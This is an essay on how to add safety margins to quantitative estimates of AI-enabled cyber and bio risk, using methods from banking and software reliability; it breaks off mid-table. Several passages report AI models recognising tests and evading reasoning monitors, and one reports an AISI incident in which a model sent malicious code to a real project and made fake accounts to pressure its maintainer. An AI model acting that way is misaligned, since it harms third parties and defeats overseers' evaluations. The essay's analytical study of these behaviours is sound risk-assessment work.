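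To account for AI, the team used scores on two public tests. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The team linked each factor in the model to one of the tests, but some of the links are weak. For example, it tied success in ransom negotiations to Cybench, reasoning that the cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the victim's files.

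Experts then translated scores into risk. For each factor, they considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. They estimated the value the factor would take if a gang had full access to an AI and that task were the hardest the AI could reliably solve. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each person, and nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to do it.

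The team could not repeat this for the other eight scenarios, so it simulated experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had the model answer as experts from five professional backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible figures. The simulated experts covered all nine scenarios, including the one the humans had covered.

In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies them. Repeating this 100,000 times produces the distribution. With the simulated experts, the ransomware scenario gave these yearly losses:

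| What the attackers' AI can do | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Every task the team selected from the two tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The $102 million for a world without AI is the product of the most likely values, so it can't be compared with the $103 million in the table, which comes from the simulation. When Murray and colleagues compared averages from the same kind of simulation, late-2025 AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

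### How far the experts disagreed

The human and simulated experts mostly agreed about probabilities. For the steps of the ransomware attack, the simulated estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. They disagreed about quantities, such as how many gangs there would be and how much damage each attack would do, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

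The human experts also disagreed with one another, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Their average estimate of total risk lay above the middle half of the distribution because a small share of very high values pulled it up. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure only a third as large. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. Some experts whose estimates were far from the rest of the group gave narrow ranges when they should have given wide ones.

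The simulated experts agreed with one another much more. They may be better informed, but they may also share the same errors because all five are versions of one AI model. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of such simulated panels, found that one came within 5.0 percentage points of a human panel, while two human panels differed by 16.6 points. So a simulated panel can be about as close to a human panel as another human panel would be, but the gap between the two human panels also shows how much the answer depends on which people a team recruits.

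### Acting on a high percentile

The most direct buffer is to act on a high percentile of the distribution instead of its most likely value. For late-2025 AI, the 95th percentile is $1.75 billion a year, 17 times the most likely figure, compared with the banks' multiplier of three. If a regulator tolerated $500 million a year in damage from this type of attack, a developer using the most likely figure would be well within the limit, but one using the 95th percentile would be at more than three times the limit.

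The SaferAI model's 95th percentile is an unusually high estimate of the average annual loss, whereas a bank's value-at-risk is the loss in an unusually bad ten days, assuming that the bank's model is right. If every expert were certain of a 1 percent annual chance of a $10 billion attack, the average annual loss and its 95th percentile would both be $100 million, and neither figure would show that a $10 billion loss was possible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably understates the total when rare attacks cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling such attacks separately.

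The size of this buffer also depends on how much the experts disagree, which makes sense only if their disagreement reflects real uncertainty. A developer could halve its buffer by recruiting like-minded people, or by replacing people with simulated experts who rarely differ. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that current tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they had also replaced the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average by removing the high values.

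### The worst expert and the worst scenario

A developer could instead act on its most pessimistic expert's estimate. This resembles Barrieu and Scandolo's worst case over a set of models, and here too, enlarging the set can raise the result but never lower it. Suppose that experts' estimates follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of nine estimates is then typically about 4.4 times the median. If all 43 specialists had agreed to take part, the highest would typically have been about 9 times the median, roughly doubling the buffer even if no expert's view had changed.

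The highest answer may also be a mistake. The expert who overlooked the baseline happened to err on the low side. If the same mistake had made the answer too high, it would have set the limit for the whole industry. A rule that dropped the highest answer would protect against this, but it would also discard that answer when it came from the one expert who had noticed something the others missed.

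Planning for only the worst of the nine scenarios is a mistake because they are separate crimes that can all happen in the same year, so their losses add up. If each costs $100 million, the total is $900 million, but a developer who acts on the worst one plans for only $100 million. Conflicting expert estimates are different because they are rival answers to the same question, and at most one is right. A cautious developer would estimate each scenario's contribution pessimistically and also allow for the others.

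The margin would also have to allow for scenarios nobody modelled, because a model's percentiles cover only the scenarios it includes. SaferAI's selection favoured attacks with a history, and Murray and colleagues mention AI worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, as a kind of novel attack this could miss. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed a small group of experts about that case. Assuming that AI able to build such worms was widely available roughly tripled their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. It also raised expected yearly damage two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These estimates are as uncertain as SaferAI's, but a single missing scenario of that size would be many times larger than the 95th percentile of the ransomware scenario.

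### The worst probability within a set distance

Economists and financial engineers have a method that needs only one estimate and a limit on how far the truth might be from it. Hansen and Sargent developed it for economic policy and set it out in their book *Robustness* (2008). Glasserman and Xu applied it to financial risk in *Robust Risk Measurement and Model Risk* (2014). Both pairs measure the distance between two probability models by relative entropy, then look for the model within the limit that gives the worst result.

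For a single event, this takes one equation. Let p be the estimated probability that the event happens in a given year, and q a rival probability. The relative entropy of the rival with respect to the estimate is

q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

The expression is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. If η is the largest distance allowed, the worst case is the value of q above p at which the expression equals η. With η = 0.01, the worst case for an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is q ≈ 0.0082, about 8 times the estimate. For an estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is q ≈ 0.0023, about 226 times the estimate.

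A simplification shows why. Write m for the multiple q/p. When both probabilities are small, the second term is close to −(q−p), and the equation becomes

m·ln(m) − m + 1 = η/p.

So the multiple depends only on the ratio of η to p. If the estimate falls tenfold and η stays the same, the right-hand side rises tenfold and the multiple rises almost as much. The table gives the multiple for several cases, calculated with the exact equation.

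| Estimate | η = 0.001 | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 | 8 | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 38 | 226 | 1,570 |

The method raises ordinary probabilities only moderately. At η = 0.01, the 6.4 percent chance that a ransomware attack succeeds becomes about 10 percent, which would raise the baseline loss from $102 million to about $160 million a year. For rare events, the result depends heavily on η. A developer that estimates a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe could report a worst case of 1 in 2,600 or 1 in 64, depending on the value of η it chooses.

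Relative entropy can help to choose η because it is the average amount of evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that each new observation would provide for the rival if the rival were true. At η = 0.01, the evidence would typically take about 300 observations to favour the rival by 20 to 1. Hansen and Sargent choose their limit similarly, by asking which rivals a statistician would struggle to rule out with the available data. A trading desk produces 250 results a year, so η = 0.01 is reasonable for a desk with slightly more than a year of data.

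For catastrophes, the same reasoning gives a much larger η. Suppose there are 50 years of records, which is more than AI has. The matching η is 0.06, and an estimate of 1 in 100,000 becomes about 1 in 100. A disaster with a 1 percent chance each year has a 60 percent chance of not happening in 50 years, so the record can't rule it out. An estimate ten times lower, 1 in a million, would still give a worst case of about 1 in 130, because the worst case now depends almost entirely on the length of the record rather than on the developer's estimate.

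Tripling the estimate, as banks do with value-at-risk, would keep η at only 1.3 times p. For an event with an estimated chance of 1 in 100,000, a record would need to cover about 230,000 years to justify such a small margin. A developer that uses a factor of three therefore needs other grounds for it, such as a good understanding of how the harm would occur.

Glasserman and Xu extend the method to a whole simulation. They reweight the simulated outcomes instead of running the simulation again, giving larger losses more weight until the new distribution is a distance η from the old one. This fails when losses have a very heavy tail, because the worst-case average is then infinite however small η is. SaferAI's distributions all have an upper limit, so the calculation would work on them, but the worst case could never exceed the highest values the fitted ranges allow.

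### When cautious assumptions multiply

Another way to be cautious is to make each input pessimistic, but in a model with many inputs this produces a much larger margin than most people expect. Suppose a loss is the product of five independent factors, each lognormal with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale. The 95th percentile of one factor is e^1.645, or about 5.2 times its median. Multiplying the five 95th percentiles gives about 3,700 times the median loss.

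The true 95th percentile of the product is far lower, because five independent factors rarely all turn out badly. Their logarithms add, so the standard deviation of the sum is √5, or about 2.24, and the 95th percentile of the product is e^(1.645 × 2.24), about 40 times the median. Stacking the five percentiles overestimates it by a factor of more than 90. The chance of a loss as large as the stacked figure is about 1 in 8,500, rather than the 1 in 20 that a 95th percentile implies.

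SaferAI's model shows the same effect. Setting every step in its ransomware attack table to the 95th percentile raises the chance of success from 6.4 to 43 percent. Doing the same with the simulated estimates for late-2025 AI, including the number of gangs, their attempts and the damage, gives a yearly loss of about $45 billion, compared with $1.75 billion at the 95th percentile of the simulation.

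Stacking margins distorts estimates less in banking, where the European Banking Authority's margins all apply to a single default rate. In the earlier example, stacking made the margin less than twice as large as independent errors would have justified. An AI risk estimate multiplies many uncertain quantities, so stacking can inflate it by a factor of 25 or 90.

But these calculations assume that the factors are independent, which isn't safe either. If factors tend to be high together, the true 95th percentile rises. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair, the 95th percentile of the five-factor product is about 580 times the median, and with perfect correlation the stacked figure of 3,700 is exactly right. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the team's LessWrong post summarising the work, one reader argued that the number of attacks could rise sharply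 if AI made them very profitable, and that defenders would respond to heavy losses by improving their defences. He thought asking experts directly for total damage would be more informative, and questioned whether the team's method was any more accurate.

Murray and colleagues do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though they expect one. If AI doubles the chance of success and the higher returns double the number of gangs, the loss rises fourfold. The simulation captures some dependence between factors because it takes all its values from one expert at a time, and an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about others. The analyst should therefore apply the margin to the total, after the simulation, and check separately whether the simulation links the factors that move together.

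### The case against conservative estimates

Some critics object to building any caution into risk estimates. In "The Perils of Prudence" (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that US regulators distorted their priorities by using deliberately high estimates of health and environmental risks. The amount of caution varies from one risk to another, so regulators rank the risks wrongly and spend too much on poorly understood ones at the expense of well-understood ones.

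Suppose that type A cyberattacks cost an expected $100 million a year, with a 95th percentile of only $150 million because the records are good. Type B attacks cost an expected $40 million, with a 95th percentile of $400 million because little is known about them. A regulator has the budget to halve the cost of one type. If it chooses by 95th percentile, it picks B and saves an expected $20 million a year, instead of the $50 million it would save by picking A. Stacking cautious assumptions makes this worse, because they raise the estimate for a risk with ten uncertain steps far more than for a risk with two.

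The usual reply appeals to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability for the second urn can explain this. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that this preference can follow from a consistent rule of judging each option by the worst probability in a set of plausible ones. The relative-entropy method is one version of that rule. By this reasoning, a regulator may treat a 1-in-100,000 estimate from nine people's judgement as worse than the same figure from decades of aircraft records.

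This shows that a cautious regulator can be consistent, but not that a regulator should share the ordinary person's dislike of unknown odds when other people's money and safety are at stake. It also doesn't determine how large the set of plausible probabilities should be, which is most of the problem for rare events, as the table of multiples shows.

Developers' incentives are a better reason for adding a margin. Nichols and Zeckhauser had in mind government analysts, who gain little from a low estimate. An AI developer has a reason to underestimate the danger of a product it wants to sell, and weak elicitation also lowers its test results. Adding a margin to an estimate that is probably too low corrects a bias and can make rankings more accurate. A margin set by a percentile rule also gives the developer a reason to study the risk, because a better-understood risk needs a smaller buffer.

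Nichols and Zeckhauser are still right that the best estimate should be kept separate from the margin added for caution. If a developer reports its expected harm, the range around it and the margin, a regulator can rank risks by expected harm and set limits using the margin. If the developer reports only the final figure, nobody can tell whether a high figure comes from a dangerous model or a poorly understood one.

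*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. The paper favors the same approach for AI, but developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees, because they train their models instead of designing them part by part and can't fully explain how they work. Developers therefore rely on probability estimates for the worst events, where those estimates are weakest.

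### Common thresholds based on expected harm

All developers could also use the same danger threshold, based on expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed this because each company currently writes its own thresholds and outsiders can't compare them. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold.

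Anterola and colleagues use a formula close to SaferAI's. The harm from one type of attack is the number of attempts a year, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. They calculate this with and without AI, and add up the differences across ten types of attack to get the increase due to AI. They then multiply the increase by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for open access through a public interface, less than 1 for vetted customers, and can be more than 1 for downloadable weights.

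The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It estimates that making an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview available to everyone would add about $68 billion a year. It compares this with $1 billion, the damage from a single incident that California's AI law treats as catastrophic, but only as a rough guide, because the $68 billion is an annual total. Under the paper's central assumptions, safeguards would have to cut dangerous users' access to about 1.5 percent of its open-access level to reduce the added harm to $1 billion a year.

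Anterola and colleagues handle uncertainty mainly by limiting what they conclude. They use single figures throughout and leave the simulation that SaferAI's method requires for later. All their dollar figures scale with the $500 billion, so the interval around that number alone puts the added harm anywhere from $14 billion to $136 billion. Open access exceeds $1 billion across that whole range, and this is their only firm claim. The result for vetted access depends on release factors that they chose without a source, so they don't claim to have settled it.

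This is a sensible way to use a rough model, but it isn't a buffer. It works for open access because the estimate is 68 times the limit, so the risk would still exceed the limit if the estimate were almost that many times too high. It doesn't help with close cases, where a bank's margin matters.

The model's assumptions are cautious in some places and not in others. It sets the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, which overstates the harm. About 73 percent of the $68 billion total comes from unskilled and low-skilled attackers, through phishing, payment fraud and common malware. According to the paper, defensive AI is most advanced against these attacks. If it prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to about $31 billion. A regulator that set priorities by the original figure would put most of its effort into the attacks that defenders handle best, which is the distortion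 that Nichols and Zeckhauser described. The model may also understate the harm, because it treats extra attacks as a fraction of today's number, while AI agents working at machine speed might not be limited by the number of criminals.

The proposed threshold is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar estimate. A model would need stronger safeguards once the lower end of a confidence interval for its completion rate is above zero, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6, while four earlier models never did. The argument for this threshold is that a first success is harder to dispute than an arbitrary line such as 5 percent.

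The chosen type of confidence interval has a lower limit above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once, so requiring the lower limit to exceed zero is the same as requiring one success. The lower limit also guards against false alarms. Guarding against missed dangers, as a bank's margin does, would require the upper limit. A model that would complete the attack one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row and staying below the threshold. After ten failures, the 95 percent upper limit on a model's success rate is still 26 percent. A developer would need 59 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent.

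The tests also fix a computing budget, but models complete more steps when they have more computation, with no sign of levelling off. A model that always fails within the budget may therefore succeed for an attacker who uses more. Testers could add a margin to the test itself by setting a larger budget than they expect attackers to have.

Rapid AI progress also makes tests outdated. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading models already scored about 93 percent on it. Only seven months earlier, SaferAI had represented a future AI as one that could solve the hardest selected Cybench task. A risk model that converts test scores into dollars needs new tests and expert estimates about as often as a bank updates its market data, and each round of estimates takes the experts up to a month of part-time work.

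For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence is too limited to support any numerical threshold. They did find that simple estimates are too low when they leave out some of the ways an attacker could succeed. An attacker who can obtain a pathogen in two independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has a 19 percent chance overall, but a model that includes only one way gives 10 percent. Using a cautious percentile of the experts' estimates for that step would not reliably correct the error, because the experts would be estimating the chance of success for one way instead of the overall chance.

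## Setting a margin before any catastrophe has happened

Some banks hold loan portfolios in which no borrower has ever defaulted, such as loans to governments or to other banks. A bank that used the observed default rate of zero as its estimate would treat these loans as riskless. AI developers have the same problem when they estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not yet happened. Pluto and Tasche, then at Germany's central bank, proposed a solution for banks in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2005). *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes their method as widely used.

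### A bound from a clean record

Pluto and Tasche ask how high the default rate could be before a clean record became hard to believe. Let p be the probability that one borrower defaults within a year, let n be the number of borrowers, and assume for now that defaults are independent. The probability that nobody defaults is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The bank picks a confidence level γ, say 95 percent, and rejects every p that would have given the clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The values that remain satisfy

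p ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n).

If none of 1,000 borrowers default, the upper bound on the default rate at 95 percent confidence is 0.30 percent. When an event hasn't occurred in n trials and n is large, the bound on its rate is close to 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without the event. By the exact formula, a developer needs 59 failed attacks in a row to show that a model's hacking success rate is below 5 percent.

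This bound is a buffer that shrinks as evidence builds up, but its size also depends on the confidence level γ, which someone has to choose. For a portfolio of 800 borrowers, the bound is 0.09 percent at 50 percent confidence and 0.86 percent at 99.9 percent, almost ten times as high. Pluto and Tasche favoured moderate levels and suggested that supervisors might set one level for all banks.

A bank can also use the records of riskier borrowers to lower the bound for safer ones. Suppose the 800 borrowers consist of 100 in the safest grade, A, 400 in grade B and 300 in the riskiest grade, C. Based only on its own 100 borrowers, none of whom defaulted, grade A has a bound of about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the bank trusts its ranking, it can assume grade A is no riskier than the others and use all 800 borrowers to lower the bound to 0.37 percent. Grade C's bound stays at 0.99 percent,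 based on its own 300 borrowers, because the records of safer borrowers put no upper limit on its risk.

A developer's newest model is usually its most capable, so it corresponds to grade C. The clean records of earlier, weaker models can't lower its bound, and it starts with almost no record of its own.

### Borrowers that fail together, and copies of one model

Defaults aren't independent, because a recession hurts many borrowers at once. Pluto and Tasche split the yearly change in the value of each borrower's assets into two parts,

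√ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · ξ,

where S is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and ξ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers. A borrower defaults when the total falls below a threshold, which the bank sets so that the overall chance of default is p. A clean year may now mean that the loans are safe, or that a good economy protected all 800 borrowers. The bound therefore rises, as their figures for ρ = 12 percent show. That was the lowest value in the Basel formula for corporate loans.

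| Confidence level | Bound if defaults are independent | Bound with 12% correlation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.15% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.29% | 0.86% | 3.0 |
| 95% | 0.37% | 1.31% | 3.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.86% | 5.29% | 6.2 |

At 95 percent confidence, the 800 correlated borrowers provide as much evidence as 227 independent ones. Correlation weakens the evidence even more when rates are very low. Under the same model, 3 million trials without a failure would support an upper bound of roughly 1 in 50,000, compared with 1 in a million if the trials were independent. If ρ reached 100 percent, the whole portfolio would behave like a single borrower, and a year without defaults would show only that p is below 95 percent.

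Copies of one AI model share their weights, so they have more in common than companies in the same economy. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. If the model randomly gives a bad answer once in many tries at the same request, separate tries are close to independent and the simple bound works. But if every copy has a flaw that appears only in certain circumstances, and the tests never create those circumstances, a million runs give no more evidence about the flaw than one run.

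Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model has a hidden flaw. If the flaw would show up in one test run out of 1,000, then 3,000 clean runs reduce the chance to about 0.05 percent. If the flaw would never show up in this kind of test, the chance stays at 1 percent even after 3 million clean runs. A flaw that every copy shares also makes the damage larger, because all the copies in use may fail when the circumstances that trigger it arise.

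### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that flight software meets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They imagined an assessor who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is then

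t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the assessor would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants a median time to first failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before testing starts.

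Changing a program makes its reliability harder to establish. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix could make a program less reliable by any amount, so engineers can trust a fix only after another long run without failures. AI developers face this problem every few months, when they change their models.

A good track record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has produced n successes in n attempts and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer that has released 20 models without a catastrophe, this is 21/22, which leaves almost a 5 percent chance that the next model is unsafe. The formula also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure that resemblance for software.

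*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a newsletter article, revisited the argument. Fast, cheap computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt had moved to whether the testing equipment and the program that judges the results could be trusted. AI developers are in that position now. Their deployed models handle billions of requests a day, so 3 million test runs are feasible for them, but they can't easily show that the runs resemble real use or that the grader catches every failure.

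Conservative Bayesian inference offers a partial solution. An assessor combines test results with a limited prior belief and assumes the worst about everything left unspecified. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early formal treatment based on the idea that nobody can be certain of a safety claim.

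Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a system fails less than once in a million runs and has no view about the remaining 10 percent. Before any tests, the worst case is that the system always fails in that 10 percent, so the chance that the next run fails is about 10 percent. After 3,000 clean runs, a system that always fails is ruled out. The worst case is now a system that fails about once in 3,000 runs, often enough to matter but rarely enough to have passed the tests. That puts the chance that the next run fails at about 1 in 70,000. An assessor with no prior opinion would put it at 1 in 3,000.

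The improvement comes from the assessor being 90 percent sure. At 50 percent, the answer would be about 1 in 11,000. Engineers can support 90 percent confidence with simple designs and with proofs that a program matches its specification. AI developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees, so they have much weaker grounds for such confidence.

Researchers are still extending the method. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure. Two earlier papers drop the assumption that tests are independent. In one of them, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that this assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic, because faulty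 software may be very likely to pass a long series of related tests.

According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), testing is futile unless the assessor starts with a certain level of confidence in the system. Below that level, good results eventually reduce the assessor's confidence. In some cases a perfect record is less reassuring than one with a few failures, because closely related tests of a bad system would often produce a perfect record.

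### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test that records only pass or fail discards information about near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, recover some of it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) by estimating each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds to it in a harmful way. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 almost always looks safe in a single try, but its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

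Those highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln Q(n) by about the same factor. They fit the law to the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then extend it to larger numbers of requests.

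For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, Q(100) is 1 in a million and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000. The values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so −ln Q falls by a third when the number of requests grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, −ln Q is 6.1 for 10,000 requests, a probability of 0.2 percent, and 4.1 for 100,000 requests, a probability of 1.7 percent. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would very probably have seen no harmful response.

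Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results from up to 90,000 others. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on a lognormal distribution.

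A developer could turn that record into a margin by multiplying each forecast by ten. In these experiments, the true figure would have exceeded the enlarged forecast in at most 28 percent of cases. Some of those misses were probably very large, because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts as the finding that 72 percent were within a factor of ten, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the true risk could still be small even with an error of that size.

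The method did better in a more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. They also tested whether different instructions from a developer would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of how often this happened were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of more than 10,000.

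This is the best available way to make a deployment-scale forecast from a clean test, but it has two limits. The largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated was at most a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the law to hold for billions of requests, but checking it there would be too expensive. They also assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt their requests to the model, and users find new uses for more capable models.

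### Models that recognise tests

Even if test requests were identical to real ones, a model could behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. The test would then measure how often the model fails when it believes it is being tested, but the developer wants to know how often it fails when it believes the situation is real. More runs would make the first estimate more precise but would not measure the second.

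Suppose a model passes 3,000 runs but recognises 90 percent of them as tests. Only 300 runs are evidence about its behaviour when it doesn't recognise a test, so the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate in that situation rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If it recognises every run, the runs provide no bound. The tester usually doesn't know how many runs the model recognised. Counting the runs in which it mentions a test gives only a minimum, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

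OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's review, describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such monitors are one of the main ways to detect whether a model suspects a test, so the two changes together make it harder to estimate the share of runs in which the model recognised the test.

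An incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows the difficulty in practice. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. It later ran the scenario again with several models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer or better at spotting tests, and the lower attack rate doesn't show which.

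Recognizing a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that thinks the target is imaginary has less reason to hold back. The institute checked this by telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate did not fall. This makes it less plausible that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the target was imaginary, although it may not have believed what it was told.

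The most promising remedy is to use real traffic, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past requests or small trial releases, and running their forecast continuously on a deployed model. But this evidence arrives only after a full or trial release, which is too late to prevent harm that a single failure could cause.

### The record of forecasts about AI

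No catastrophe has happened that could be compared with developers' estimates, but many forecasts of what AI will be able to do can be compared with outcomes. The most relevant forecasts concern biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed laboratory experiments.

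Most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to have teams of virologists take the test. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top performers by April 2025. Most were therefore wrong about the date by more than five years, and by the experts' own answers, the risk was already five times their baseline estimate.

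Forecasters later made the opposite mistake about a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

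| Group | Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people in the first group and four in the second, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. But it suggests that the forecasters expected far too much. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent for the group with AI.

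The two studies suggest that a single margin for the whole risk estimate would be a mistake. Forecasters underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated what novices could do with the models in a laboratory. A developer therefore has good grounds to adjust its forecast of a test score upward. For the step from a test score to a real attack, one of the few checks so far suggests a downward adjustment. But that trial used mid-2025 models and its result rests on nine successful novices, so it would be rash to cut a safety margin because of it.

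Other records mostly show that forecasters underestimated AI. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, took part in a forecasting tournament. Three of its AI questions were about benchmark scores, and one was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts in the field had given them 24.6 percent.

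The errors do not all go one way, however. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, included forecasts for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that coding ability had advanced at 0.66 times the pace shown in the original graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace shown in the corrected version.

### Turning forecast errors into a margin

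Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 surveyed forecasters for the end of 2025 with the results. The comparison gives enough data for a worked example, and four of the tests have scores in percent.

Forecast misses near 100 percent are hard to compare with misses near 50 percent, so the last column below uses log-odds. The log-odds of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)). A positive number in that column means AI did better than forecast.

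| Test | Median forecast | Result | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
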